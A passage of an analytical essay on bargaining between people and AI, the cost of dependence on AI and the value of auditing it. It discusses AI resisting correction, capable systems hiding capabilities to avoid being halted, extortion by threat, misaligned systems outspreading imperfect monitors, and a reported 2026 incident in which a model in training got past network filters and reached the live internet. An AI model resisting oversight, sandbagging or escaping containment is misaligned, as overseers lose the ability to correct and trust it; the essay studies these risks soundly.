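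Training may also produce an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as approval ratings. In the model, an AI with an α of 0.94 whose stand-in changes only half as much as real welfare does behaves like one with an α of about 0.89, which is too low in this example.

Alignment also has to last as developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. Like Lo and Zhao, Mohseni models selection among these systems, and assumes that they spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave more to people are at a disadvantage. Suppose aligned systems leave 10 per cent of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30 per cent of the misaligned systems and take half their resources, the average penalty is 15 per cent and aligned systems spread faster. If monitors catch only 10 per cent, the average penalty is 5 per cent and misaligned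 systems spread faster.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the outcome also depends on how many of those systems are misaligned at the start. With the 30 per cent detection rate, misaligned systems die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it, because as they spread, fewer honest monitors remain. So even people with no work left to offer would have a strong reason to want AI systems understood well enough to tell which ones are aligned.

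### Threats, scarce inputs and early promises

People can also get better terms if they can make the AI lose something in a breakdown. Mohseni calls this loss γ and measures it as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI with no concern for people would then give up as much as 1 − θ + γ.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest two ways to make conflict risky for an AI. One is an off switch, even if it worked only some of the time. The other is a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Using it might hurt people only modestly, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware.

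γ shrinks as AI grows, which weakens people's protection. Suppose that θ is 1, people need a tenth of the resources, and they can destroy 20 units of an AI's output. If the AI can produce 100 units, they can threaten a fifth of its output, which is enough to protect them. If it can produce 1,000, they can threaten only a fiftieth, which is too little. An AI that tolerates people only because of what they could destroy also has a reason to get around the threat, since it would do better without them.

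A party also has leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. If an AI needs technicians and ten similar towns can supply them, the towns will undercut one another until a deal leaves a town no better off than it would be without one, however badly the AI needs technicians. The towns could avoid this by bargaining together, as Emerson's weaker parties do when they form a coalition.

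Control of chips and data centres is harder to undercut, but it benefits only the few who have it. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of people control what the AI depends on. They stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI is not aligned with them at all. Everyone else needs an alignment (α) of 0.81 to be better off when θ is only 0.5. Most of that gap comes from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the elite's bargaining power and risks, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

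An AI's promises are worth most if people secure them early. Suppose people can stop the development of a more independent AI this year but not next year. Both sides might gain if development continued under today's terms, but next year the AI will be strong enough to demand better ones. Unless something binds it to a promise to keep today's terms, people may be right to stop development, even though both sides lose by it. Political scientists explain some wars the same way, arguing that a declining country attacks because it doesn't trust a rising one to keep its word.

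A moderately aligned AI can make this problem worse. Mohseni calculated the outcomes for a range of future levels of independence and bargaining power. With an α of 0, people stopped development in 65 per cent of cases when both sides could have gained from continuing. With an α of 0.8, the share rose to 86 per cent, because people were already doing well and had more to lose. It fell to zero only once α passed about 0.995.

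A binding promise would prevent the waste, but the two sides would still have to bargain over its terms, and people would get better terms while the AI still needed them. The promise would also have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. A rule to halt any AI that proves highly capable also gives capable systems a reason to look less capable, which makes them harder to understand.

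Poor understanding makes bargaining harder. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war* that conflict between humans and AI is especially likely partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. A negotiator who doesn't know how much the other side would lose from a breakdown may demand too much and cause one, or ask for too little. While people still have leverage, a good estimate of θ could get them better terms. Once θ is 1 and γ is close to zero, they would have nothing to bargain with, so the same estimate couldn't improve their terms.

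### Whether an AI that doesn't need people would harm them

An AI with a goal it could complete, such as proving a particular theorem, might have no use for most of the world's resources. Mohseni tested how much this matters by running the model with thousands of combinations of parameter values. In those where AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm, the typical α required was 0.98 if the AI's use for resources grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. These numbers depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but the difference is large enough to make giving AI goals it can complete worth pursuing as a safety measure.

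Economic growth could help in a similar way. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the amount an AI gives up by leaving people enough would stay the same. With κ = 1,000 and s = 100, for example, κx_h is still 10 and the required α is still 0.94. But people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is, while an AI with an open-ended goal could use anything it got.

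The economic researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that an AI that doesn't need people has little reason to harm them. In a discussion under his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he compares future humans to today's hunter-gatherers. A modern state could easily hurt hunter-gatherers, but they seldom get in anyone's way. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them. In his view, harming humans similarly becomes easier but less useful as they lose influence.

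Barnett considers the reply that people harm wild animals without meaning to, by clearing forests and building roads. He expects humans to do better than wild animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might keep up by enhancing their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms that protect the weak, since today's systems could one day be weaker than their successors.

Mohseni accepts part of this argument. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, δ would be zero and people would keep what they had before AI. So the disagreement is mostly about whether AI would want the same land, energy and materials as people. The history of hunter-gatherers isn't reassuring. Farmers and settlers took most of the land hunter-gatherers once used, and they often wanted the land itself, whether or not the people there posed a threat.

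Replying to Barnett, Steven Byrnes worried that a negotiated settlement could amount to extortion. An AI might ask for money in return for not releasing a pandemic, and people would be better off paying than refusing. It could then ask for more. Barnett replied that such cases might occur but wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth.

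An increase in total wealth can still leave one side poorer. When the farmer and the newcomer work together, their combined income rises from $80 to $100, but the farmer's falls from $40 to $35. Barnett thinks humans could still secure a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view. He could be right if the gains from AI are so large that even a poor bargain leaves people rich.

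People may also want the power to correct an AI, and even an AI with modest needs has a reason to resist this. Mohseni considers an AI that has nearly all the bargaining power and is fully achieving a limited goal. If people value control as much as consumption and would certainly use it to correct the AI, the AI needs an α of at least 0.67 to let them keep control. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of correcting it, an α of 0.17 might be enough. Effective oversight is therefore harder for such an AI to accept than weak oversight.

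### Whether law could replace need

Salib and Goldstein want to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property, which the owner can switch off or retrain. A capable system with its own goals would have reason to resist, and people would then have more reason to shut it down. Each side would do best by striking first, although both would be better off if neither did.

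Trade could change this by giving both sides something to lose. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a side that strikes first wins 10 points and ends the game, while honest trade brings each side 4 points a round. Trade is the better choice if it lasts three rounds, because each side then earns 12 points. Rights would also make punishment possible, because a court can fine an AI system that owns property or bar it from certain business. For example, the law could forbid such systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight.

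Salib and Goldstein suggest granting these rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could still force such systems to work for them and keep all the gains, so choosing to share would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

But the proposal depends on people having something to trade. If each round brought in 1 point rather than 4, an AI would need more than ten rounds to do better by trading than by striking first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that human labour has to remain valuable to AI for the rights to keep people safe in the long run. Like Noah Smith, they rely on comparative advantage to keep it valuable, and they accept that this argument fails if AI and people compete for energy. They also accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

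Even a lasting peace could leave people with very little. In another of their examples, war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning what was left. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so each would prefer any peaceful split that gave it more. But if the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war destroyed only 1 per cent, it would fight unless peace gave it at least about 94 per cent, which would leave people about 6 per cent at most. By Mohseni's standard, that would be too little even if AI had made human resources ten times as productive.

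The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful about very powerful AI. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he argues that an AI too strong to punish might still leave people enough to keep them productive, much as a sensible dictator taxes his subjects rather than robbing them of everything. Suppose an AI could either take 100 units from people this year and only 20 a year afterwards, because they would stop producing much, or tax them 60 units every year. Taxing gives the AI more value if it values next year's income more than half as much as this year's. Thompson expects AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan.

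Thompson adds that people might move to the territory of a less greedy AI, or produce only enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance. All these protections depend on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit harms such as pollution, but it is hard to see what they would pay with. Thompson's argument best explains why an AI that still needs people might not ruin them, and even then they could be worse off than before AI.

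If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, as many people expect, the other party to the bargain in Mohseni's model is whoever controls the tool, and α measures how much that group cares about everyone else. Human owners have some advantages over the uncaring AI in the model, since they can eat only so much and live in only so many houses, and most care at least a little about other people. But an owner who wanted to win an arms race or settle other planets could use almost any amount of resources.

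Laws could also restrain those owners and protect people who had lost their economic leverage, but only if someone enforced the laws. If human officials could no longer enforce them, the job would fall to AI systems, and people's safety would depend on whether those systems, or whoever controlled them, cared about protecting people.

### Mitochondria and draught horses

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which help power the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have survived inside their hosts for over a billion years, but most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control. Domestic animals have also become numerous, on terms that people set. Mohseni points out that humans in this position would be the domesticated partner, which isn't what most people hope for from AI.

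A host can lose its mitochondria when it finds a substitute for them. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in the guts of animals, has none at all, according to the genetic study *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*. Cells need small clusters of iron and sulphur, which mitochondria help to make in most complex cells. *Monocercomonoides* instead uses machinery that its ancestors acquired from bacteria. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, a close relative has both this machinery and a reduced form of mitochondrion, which suggests that the substitute came before the loss.

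Such a complete loss of mitochondria seems to be rare. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* reports that by 2023 biologists had conclusively shown it in only one organism, although that organism's relatives may have lost theirs too. Many other organisms have kept shrunken mitochondria that no longer produce energy. But AI companies, unlike evolution, are deliberately looking for substitutes.

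Draught horses are a closer comparison, because people replaced them deliberately and within a few decades. Between 1880 and 1920, horses and mules on American farms ate the output of about 22 per cent of the country's harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines ate another 5 per cent, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*. The land that fed them peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres. Farmers gave up that much land because they couldn't work the rest without horses. When tractors and lorries could do the job, the land went to other uses and most of the horses disappeared.

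People can protect themselves in ways that horses couldn't when the tractor arrived, because people can form unions, vote and see such a change coming. Horses did recover in number. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put their population in the United States at ten million and still growing. People keep these horses mostly out of affection and for the pleasure of riding, which in Mohseni's terms means that the owners have a high enough α. Even so, Kilby wondered whether rising land prices would mean that only the rich could afford to keep horses.

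## Why dependence on AI is hard to reverse

An American farmer who replaced his horses with a tractor could have bought a team back from a neighbour in the first year. Thirty years later, he would have needed animals that few people still bred, fields of oats to feed them and somebody who knew how to drive them. He was still free to give up the tractor, but the withdrawal cost had risen beyond what most farmers could pay.

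Handing work to AI doesn't have to create dependence that is hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The right to decide costs almost nothing to keep, but maintaining other ways of getting the work done costs money every year, and an organisation whose AI works well will be tempted to cut that expense.

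### What a stop would cost

Suppose a hospital discovers that its triage system ranks some patients too low, and estimates the resulting harm at $2 million a year. In the system's first year, the hospital could return triage to its nurses for an extra $500,000 a year, so it should. Ten years later, the fault is just as bad and the managers have the same authority, but doing without the system would cost $6 million a year, which gives them a reason to leave it running.

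Part of the $6 million is lost output. The hospital now treats more patients than nurses could sort on their own, so without the system it would have to turn some away. It would also have to recruit and train a new team of nurses and find them an office, because it has closed the old posts and given their office to another department. More money wouldn't speed this up much, so if recruiting and training take two years, the hospital faces two years of poor triage.

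Contracts can also make it harder to abandon the system. The hospital may owe its supplier a fee for leaving early, or have promised an insurer waiting times that it can meet only with the system. Competition can add pressure, since a nearby hospital that keeps its own system also keeps its short queues. The director who championed the system would have to admit publicly that it was a mistake. That embarrassment doesn't harm patients, but it can affect the decision because the director is the one who makes it. The money already spent on the system shouldn't affect the decision, because it is gone either way, but people often find such spending hard to ignore.

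The hospital could reduce the disruption by stopping only part of the system. If the fault affects only patients with chest pain, nurses could assess those patients and leave the rest to the AI. But the hospital can do this only if it knows where the fault is, so good information about a system can make stopping it less disruptive.

Giving up AI costs more when many organisations do it at once. A single hospital that stops using a model can hire agency nurses for a few months, but if hundreds of hospitals use the same model, they may all learn of a fault in the same week and compete for the same nurses. Switching AI suppliers is probably much easier than going back to human work, but it still took the Pentagon more than seven months.

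### Knowing that a stop is needed and not ordering it

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyzes AI with a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, here a person or a team, sends orders to a system and gets reports back. The analyst examines how each part of this loop could fail.

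Many of the resulting scenarios involve ignorance. The controllers may overestimate what the AI can do, or the AI may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. But in one scenario the controllers know they should take the system offline or restrict it, and they don't. Barrett and colleagues give several reasons. The organisation may earn its income from the system, or an essential service may be unable to run without it. Powerful investors may resist any limit on their returns. The people in charge may also have committed so much money and reputation to the project that they are slow to admit the problem.

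Better understanding of the AI wouldn't help these controllers, since they already know enough to see that they should act. They would need a less damaging way to stop, or someone with less to lose who could order them to stop.

A list of hazards shows how control could fail, but not how often it does. Leaving a faulty triage system running while looking for a replacement can be reasonable, since having no triage at all can be worse. But a director who is protecting patients and one who is protecting a career can both say that the hospital can't cope without the system. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if they have their own estimate of how much harm withdrawing it would do.

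The ability to stop a system can also fade without anyone noticing. Drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, and controllers whose understanding of the system is out of date. An organisation may even relax its safety rules after a period without incidents, although it may only have been lucky. Several weaknesses can then build up before a single event exposes them all.

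### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

Companies do sometimes halt work on their AI models. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in a training run, meant to search an offline copy of the web, found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Its safety case (the argument that the training was safe) had relied on the model having no access to the live internet.

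OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates its pause in training from 20 September to 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company resumed with tighter security and no internet access for its most advanced models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, but by November OpenAI had a central system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

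OpenAI lost about eleven days of work on its strongest models because of the pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described this as a competitive disadvantage, because a laboratory that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals. Safeguards also require continuing resources. In August OpenAI had introduced safety monitoring that used about 20 per cent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

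OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, had shown little sign of waiting. That same month, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models on different schedules as both prepared to go public. The American government didn't offer to hold rivals back either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and gave its lead over China as the reason.

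OpenAI paused despite strong competitive pressure, for the second time in three months, and it expected to pause again. But the pause affected training, testing and internal use. It delayed benefits that customers did not yet rely on, and OpenAI bore most of the burden.

A system in wide public use would be harder to stop because stopping it would mostly harm its users. Some would have stopped maintaining their old methods, and a firm that had built its own product on the model would lose sales from the first hour. Users would press the company to switch the system back on, probably before the company had found the fault. The 35-second halt measures how fast OpenAI can stop a model's output, but not how long a hospital could manage without the model.

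OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require every AI laboratory to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. If all the laboratories paused training together, none would fall behind the others. A joint pause works less well for systems already in use. A hospital that loses one model can switch to another. Shutting down every model at once would avoid putting any one laboratory at a disadvantage, but it would also remove the hospital's easiest substitute.

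### Experiments on losing skill

Losing a skill makes it harder both to stop using an AI system and to understand it. A nurse who hasn't done triage for years would do it badly without the system and would need longer to judge whether the system's ranking was right. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises g(E), the burden of becoming informed.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google by 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers reviewed and approved it. Those engineers still have to take over when the code is wrong or the assistant is unavailable. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people in such a role can become passive supervisors who no longer follow a situation closely enough to spot a problem or step in.

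The best experimental evidence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three experiments and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

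| Problems done alone at the end | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a short test before the assistant appeared, and the gap was 6 points. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment could have been due to chance.

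How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had scored similarly at the start. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who mainly asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

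This result fits a distinction that Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026) draw in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*. Handing over routine work such as formatting is mostly harmless, but handing over the reasoning through which people learn can leave them with good work that they can't explain or defend. The paper also repeats the criticism that much research on AI in education measures how well students do while they still have the AI. Their performance afterwards matters more for estimating how much people would lose without AI.

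These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill built up over years. The control group had also just practised a dozen problems, so some of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed. A nurse with a sick patient also has much more reason to keep trying than a volunteer with a fraction problem.

Evidence from experienced professionals is closer to the hospital's situation but less certain. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they worked with AI that helps to find adenomas. After they had got used to the AI, the rate in examinations without it was 22.4 per cent, about a fifth lower.

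The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the fall, and that the journal published a correction to restore a factor missing from the analysis. The result supports measuring doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is a weak basis for predicting how fast that performance will decline.

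According to Singh and colleagues' summary of Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment, programmers who relied on AI while learning an unfamiliar software library gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. Programmers need these skills to check code that an AI has written. Liu and colleagues list the experiment among earlier work with small samples, so the direction of its results is more informative than the size of any effect.

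None of this research shows how long the losses last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and they say it is unknown whether the effect would persist for hours or days, or grow with months of use. How long the losses last makes a large difference to how hard it is to stop using AI. If a doctor's skill returns after a week of practice, a hospital can plan for a week of weaker performance. If it takes a year, or if younger doctors never learned the skill, the hospital may have no realistic way to stop using AI.

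### The reliability paradox

A better AI system can make this problem worse. If it rarely fails, people get little practice at doing the work themselves or dealing with its mistakes. Singh and colleagues express this old observation about automation as a formula for workers who are less skilled at a task than the AI.

Let h be the share of cases that people work themselves, and π the share in which the AI fails. The worker's skill fades at a rate γ in the cases left to the AI. In the cases she works, she learns at a rate φ, but only when the AI fails. Her skill stays constant when what she learns makes up for what she loses:

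φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives h = γ/(φπ + γ).

If a worker gains as much skill from each AI failure she handles as she loses from each case she leaves to the AI, and the AI fails in 10 per cent of cases, she must handle about 91 of every 100 cases to keep her skill. The AI fails in about nine of those 91, and what she learns from these failures makes up for the nine cases she leaves to it. If the AI fails in only 1 per cent of cases, she must handle 99 of every 100, because she learns from only about one failure, which makes up for only one case left to the AI.

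Bauer estimates these rates for several occupations and gets a required share of 75 per cent for software development and 92 per cent for radiology. The radiology figure is higher largely because AI fails in 10 per cent of cases there, compared with 30 per cent in software development. Raising or lowering the assumed rate of skill loss by half keeps the radiology figure between 85 and 94 per cent. But Bauer describes the inputs as rough orders of magnitude, so the results are not precise enough for planning hospital staffing.

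The assumption that people learn only from failures probably makes the shares too high. A radiologist who reads a scan without seeing the AI's opinion gets practice even if the AI would have been right. Bauer therefore adds a number κ, which measures how much people learn from checking a correct output, as a fraction of what they learn from a failure. The required share becomes

h = γ/(φ(κ + π(1 − κ)) + γ).

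With equal rates and a κ of 0.1, people must work 84 per cent of cases when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. With a κ of 0.5, the shares are 65 and 66 per cent, so the paradox almost disappears. If checking a correct output teaches as much as a failure does (κ = 1), people must work half the cases however reliable the AI is.

Bauer thinks κ is close to zero. He cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced doctors rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8 per cent when the AI suggested a wrong answer. This shows that a wrong suggestion can badly mislead people, but it is weak evidence about what they learn from checking a right one. κ surely depends on how people check. A doctor who reaches her own conclusion first probably learns much more than one who glances at the AI's answer and agrees.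 Whether she has a motive to check properly is a separate problem.

Even where people could keep their skills, their employer may not want to pay for it. Suppose training lets a worker get 20 more of every 100 cases right when she works alone. If the AI fails in 100 of 1,000 cases, the training saves 20 of them, but if it fails in only 10, the training saves 2. As the AI becomes more reliable, people need more practice to stay skilled, while the employer has less reason to provide it. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave cuts back on practice for this reason. The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect this decision, because the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI fails.

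An average failure rate can hide the most important risk. A 1 per cent rate might mean that a triage system ranks one patient in every hundred wrongly, or that it works perfectly except for three or four days a year, when it doesn't work at all. In the second case, the hospital needs enough skilled nurses to handle every patient on those days. If it plans for the average case, it could keep far too few.

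Workers who are free to leave can push firms to rely less on AI. Workers learn little from a job in which AI does most of the work, so firms that can't compete on pay may offer more practice to attract good staff. But the firm that pays for the practice may lose the worker to a rival. Singh and colleagues find that when workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches them, their freedom to leave reduces practice further.

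### Unassisted work and fallback drills

Some organisations already make people do part of the work without AI. Singh and colleagues list several methods, including AI-free settings and a minimum number of unassisted cases before a worker gets access to the AI. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to define a problem before they use AI on it.

Such rules can do harm if the AI is better than the people. At a triage desk, more patients might come to harm during a shift without it. It is safer for the nurse to record her own ranking of the patients before she sees the AI's. She then practises on real patients, who still benefit from the AI's opinion. This takes extra time, but the hospital can also use the nurses' initial rankings to check whether their judgement is getting worse.

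Changing the AI itself might also help. Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that asks questions or gives hints could preserve people's skills better than one that gives complete answers, though they haven't tested this. They doubt that leaving it to users would be enough, because a quick answer is always tempting. They also cite a study of high-school students in which a more restrained AI tutor prevented some, but not all, of the harm to later unaided work.

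A fallback drill tests whether the whole organisation can manage without the system. For one shift, the hospital might put extra staff on duty and have the nurses do triage on their own. The system would keep running in the background so that a supervisor could step in if it detected an emergency the nurses had missed. The drill would reveal practical problems that individual skill tests could not, such as a missing form or a database that only the AI can search. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find similar hidden weaknesses, and checks whenever an organisation changes its system.

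A drill of one shift a month wouldn't keep the nurses' skills up by itself. With three shifts a day, it would cover about 1 per cent of the hospital's work, far below the share that the formula requires even if checking teaches people as much as failures do. The drill would mainly be useful for measuring the withdrawal cost. If the nurses can sort 12 patients an hour without the system and 20 with it, the hospital knows how many patients it would have to send elsewhere, and can arrange this with nearby hospitals in advance. The result would also be evidence against a director's claim that stopping was impossible.

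## When it pays to understand what you depend on

A fallback drill is worth running only if the result might change what the hospital does. The same is true of an audit or a study of how an AI model works. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision's outcome, on average.

Washburn argues in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a paper on military planning, that information has value only if someone with a decision to make is uncertain and has the power to use the answer. Washburn recalls an American general's worry that soldiers who got more information might "just die smarter". Suppose a commander sees a tank that probably belongs to the enemy but has a one in ten chance of being friendly. Learning which side it belongs to could prevent a disaster. The commander would remove more uncertainty by the standard measure (1 bit, compared with 0.47) by finding out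 whether its serial number is odd or even, but that wouldn't affect the decision to fire.

Some facts about an AI model don't help the people who depend on it. An engineer could learn a lot about how a triage model represents a patient's age without helping a hospital that needs to know whether the model gives chest pain too low a priority.

### What finding a flaw is worth

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a probability q that its triage system has a serious flaw. An undetected flaw would cost L, withdrawing the system would cost W, and repairing it would cost R. The hospital will keep the system unless it learns of a flaw.

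Without an investigation, the hospital expects to lose qL. If it investigates and finds the flaw, it can choose the cheaper of withdrawal and repair, and so lose min(W, R) instead of L. Finding out is therefore worth

q × (L − min(W, R)),

or nothing if that is negative, because the hospital would then do better to live with the flaw. With q = 0.1 and the other amounts in thousands of dollars, the formula gives:

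| Undetected flaw (L) | Withdrawal (W) | Repair (R) | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | impossible | 8 |
| 100 | 90 | impossible | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | impossible | 0 |
| 200 | 90 | impossible | 11 |
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 7 |

A reliable $5,000 audit is worth buying if withdrawal costs $20,000 but not if withdrawal costs $90,000, even though the flaw is equally likely and harmful in both cases.

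Growing dependence tends to raise both L, the harm from a flaw, and W, the cost of withdrawing the system. A hospital that sends twice as many patients through the system exposes twice as many to any flaw, and would find it harder to manage without the system. If L rises to 200 while W stays at 90, finding out whether the system is flawed is worth $11,000. If W also rises to 190, the value falls back to $1,000. When a flaw can't be repaired, growing dependence strengthens the motive to investigate only if it raises L by more than it raises W.

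This changes if the hospital can repair the system cheaply, because then it doesn't need to withdraw it. With R at 30 and L at 200, finding out whether the system is flawed is worth $17,000 even if withdrawal is not an option. The more such a hospital depends on the system, the more reason it has to look for flaws.

But few hospitals can repair an AI model themselves. They need the supplier, and a supplier that knows its customer can't leave may charge more. If the supplier asked $85,000 for the repair in the last row of the table, the value of finding out would drop from $7,000 to $1,500. A hospital can avoid this by negotiating a right to repairs before it depends on the system.

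Knowledge can also help people prepare for a flaw they can't remove. Suppose repair and withdrawal are impossible, but $10,000 of extra checks by nurses would cut the harm from $100,000 to $40,000. The flaw would then cost $50,000 in total instead of $100,000. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, finding out is worth $5,000.

People who barely depend on a system also have little reason to study it. The formula applies only if the hospital would keep the system without learning more. If repair were impossible and withdrawal cost less than $10,000, the expected harm from a flaw (qL), a hospital that knew nothing more should drop the system. An investigation could still help by showing that the system was safe to keep, but if withdrawal cost only $1,000, the investigation would be worth just $900. With L at $100,000, the value of investigating peaks at $9,000 when the cost of withdrawal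 (W) is $10,000, then falls to zero as W approaches L. The motive to investigate is therefore strongest at a moderate level of dependence.

Real audits make mistakes, which further weakens the most dependent organisations' motive to audit. If an audit catches every flawed system but also flags a fifth of the sound ones, then out of 100 systems it would flag the 10 with flaws and 18 of the 90 without. A flagged system has only a 36 per cent chance of being flawed, so keeping it has an expected cost of about $36,000. A hospital that could withdraw it for $20,000 should do so, and the audit is worth $4,400. If withdrawal cost $40,000, the hospital should keep the system even when it is flagged, which makes this audit worthless, though a perfect one would be worth $6,000. Dependent organisations need stronger evidence to justify withdrawing a system, and current methods may not be able to provide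 it.

### When free information is worth nothing

These calculations are instances of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in a short note in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. Let g(k, j) be what act j is worth if the investigation gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

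Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best act for each result after seeing it, while on the right she has to pick one act for all of them. In the first row of the table, a hospital that doesn't know whether its system is flawed expects to lose $10,000 if it keeps the system and $20,000 if it withdraws it. If it knows, it withdraws only a flawed system and expects to lose $2,000. The $8,000 in the table is the difference between that and the $10,000 loss from keeping the system without knowing. If the same act is best whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the information is worth nothing, even if it is free.

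The theorem assumes that investigating does no damage. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. An audit can also do damage, because a hospital that knew about a flaw and kept using the system might face a larger compensation claim than one that never knew. A hospital that couldn't repair or withdraw the system could therefore be better off not auditing it, although its patients would not be.

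The theorem also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from what they learn and then choose the best action. A director who would hide a bad audit to protect a career doesn't fit this assumption, nor does someone too frightened of bad news to take it in.

### Voters and captive customers

The hospital controls its own triage system, so it can act on what it learns. A citizen who worries about her government's use of AI is less able to do so. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that most citizens have no good reason to study politics in order to vote well, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Suppose the better party would be worth $100,000 to a voter and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the result. Voting correctly is then worth one cent to her, or two cents if the stakes double.

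Downs allowed exceptions for people who enjoy being well informed, expect a very close election, want to influence other people's votes, or lobby the government. Everyone picks up some political information without effort, by talking to friends or listening to the radio on the way to work. Beyond that, he thought ignorance was sensible in a large democracy, however much a citizen stood to lose.

The calculation comes out differently for voters who care about other people. If the better party would be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election is worth $3,000 to the country. A public-spirited voter might well spend an evening reading about AI policy for that. But most of the benefit goes to others, so when millions of people rely on the same AI system, it is unclear who will do the work of understanding it.

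In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation or product can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. People who can't leave have more reason to complain, since it is their only way to get something better. A hospital that can't change the supplier of its triage system should therefore be more interested in the system's flaws than one that is about to switch.

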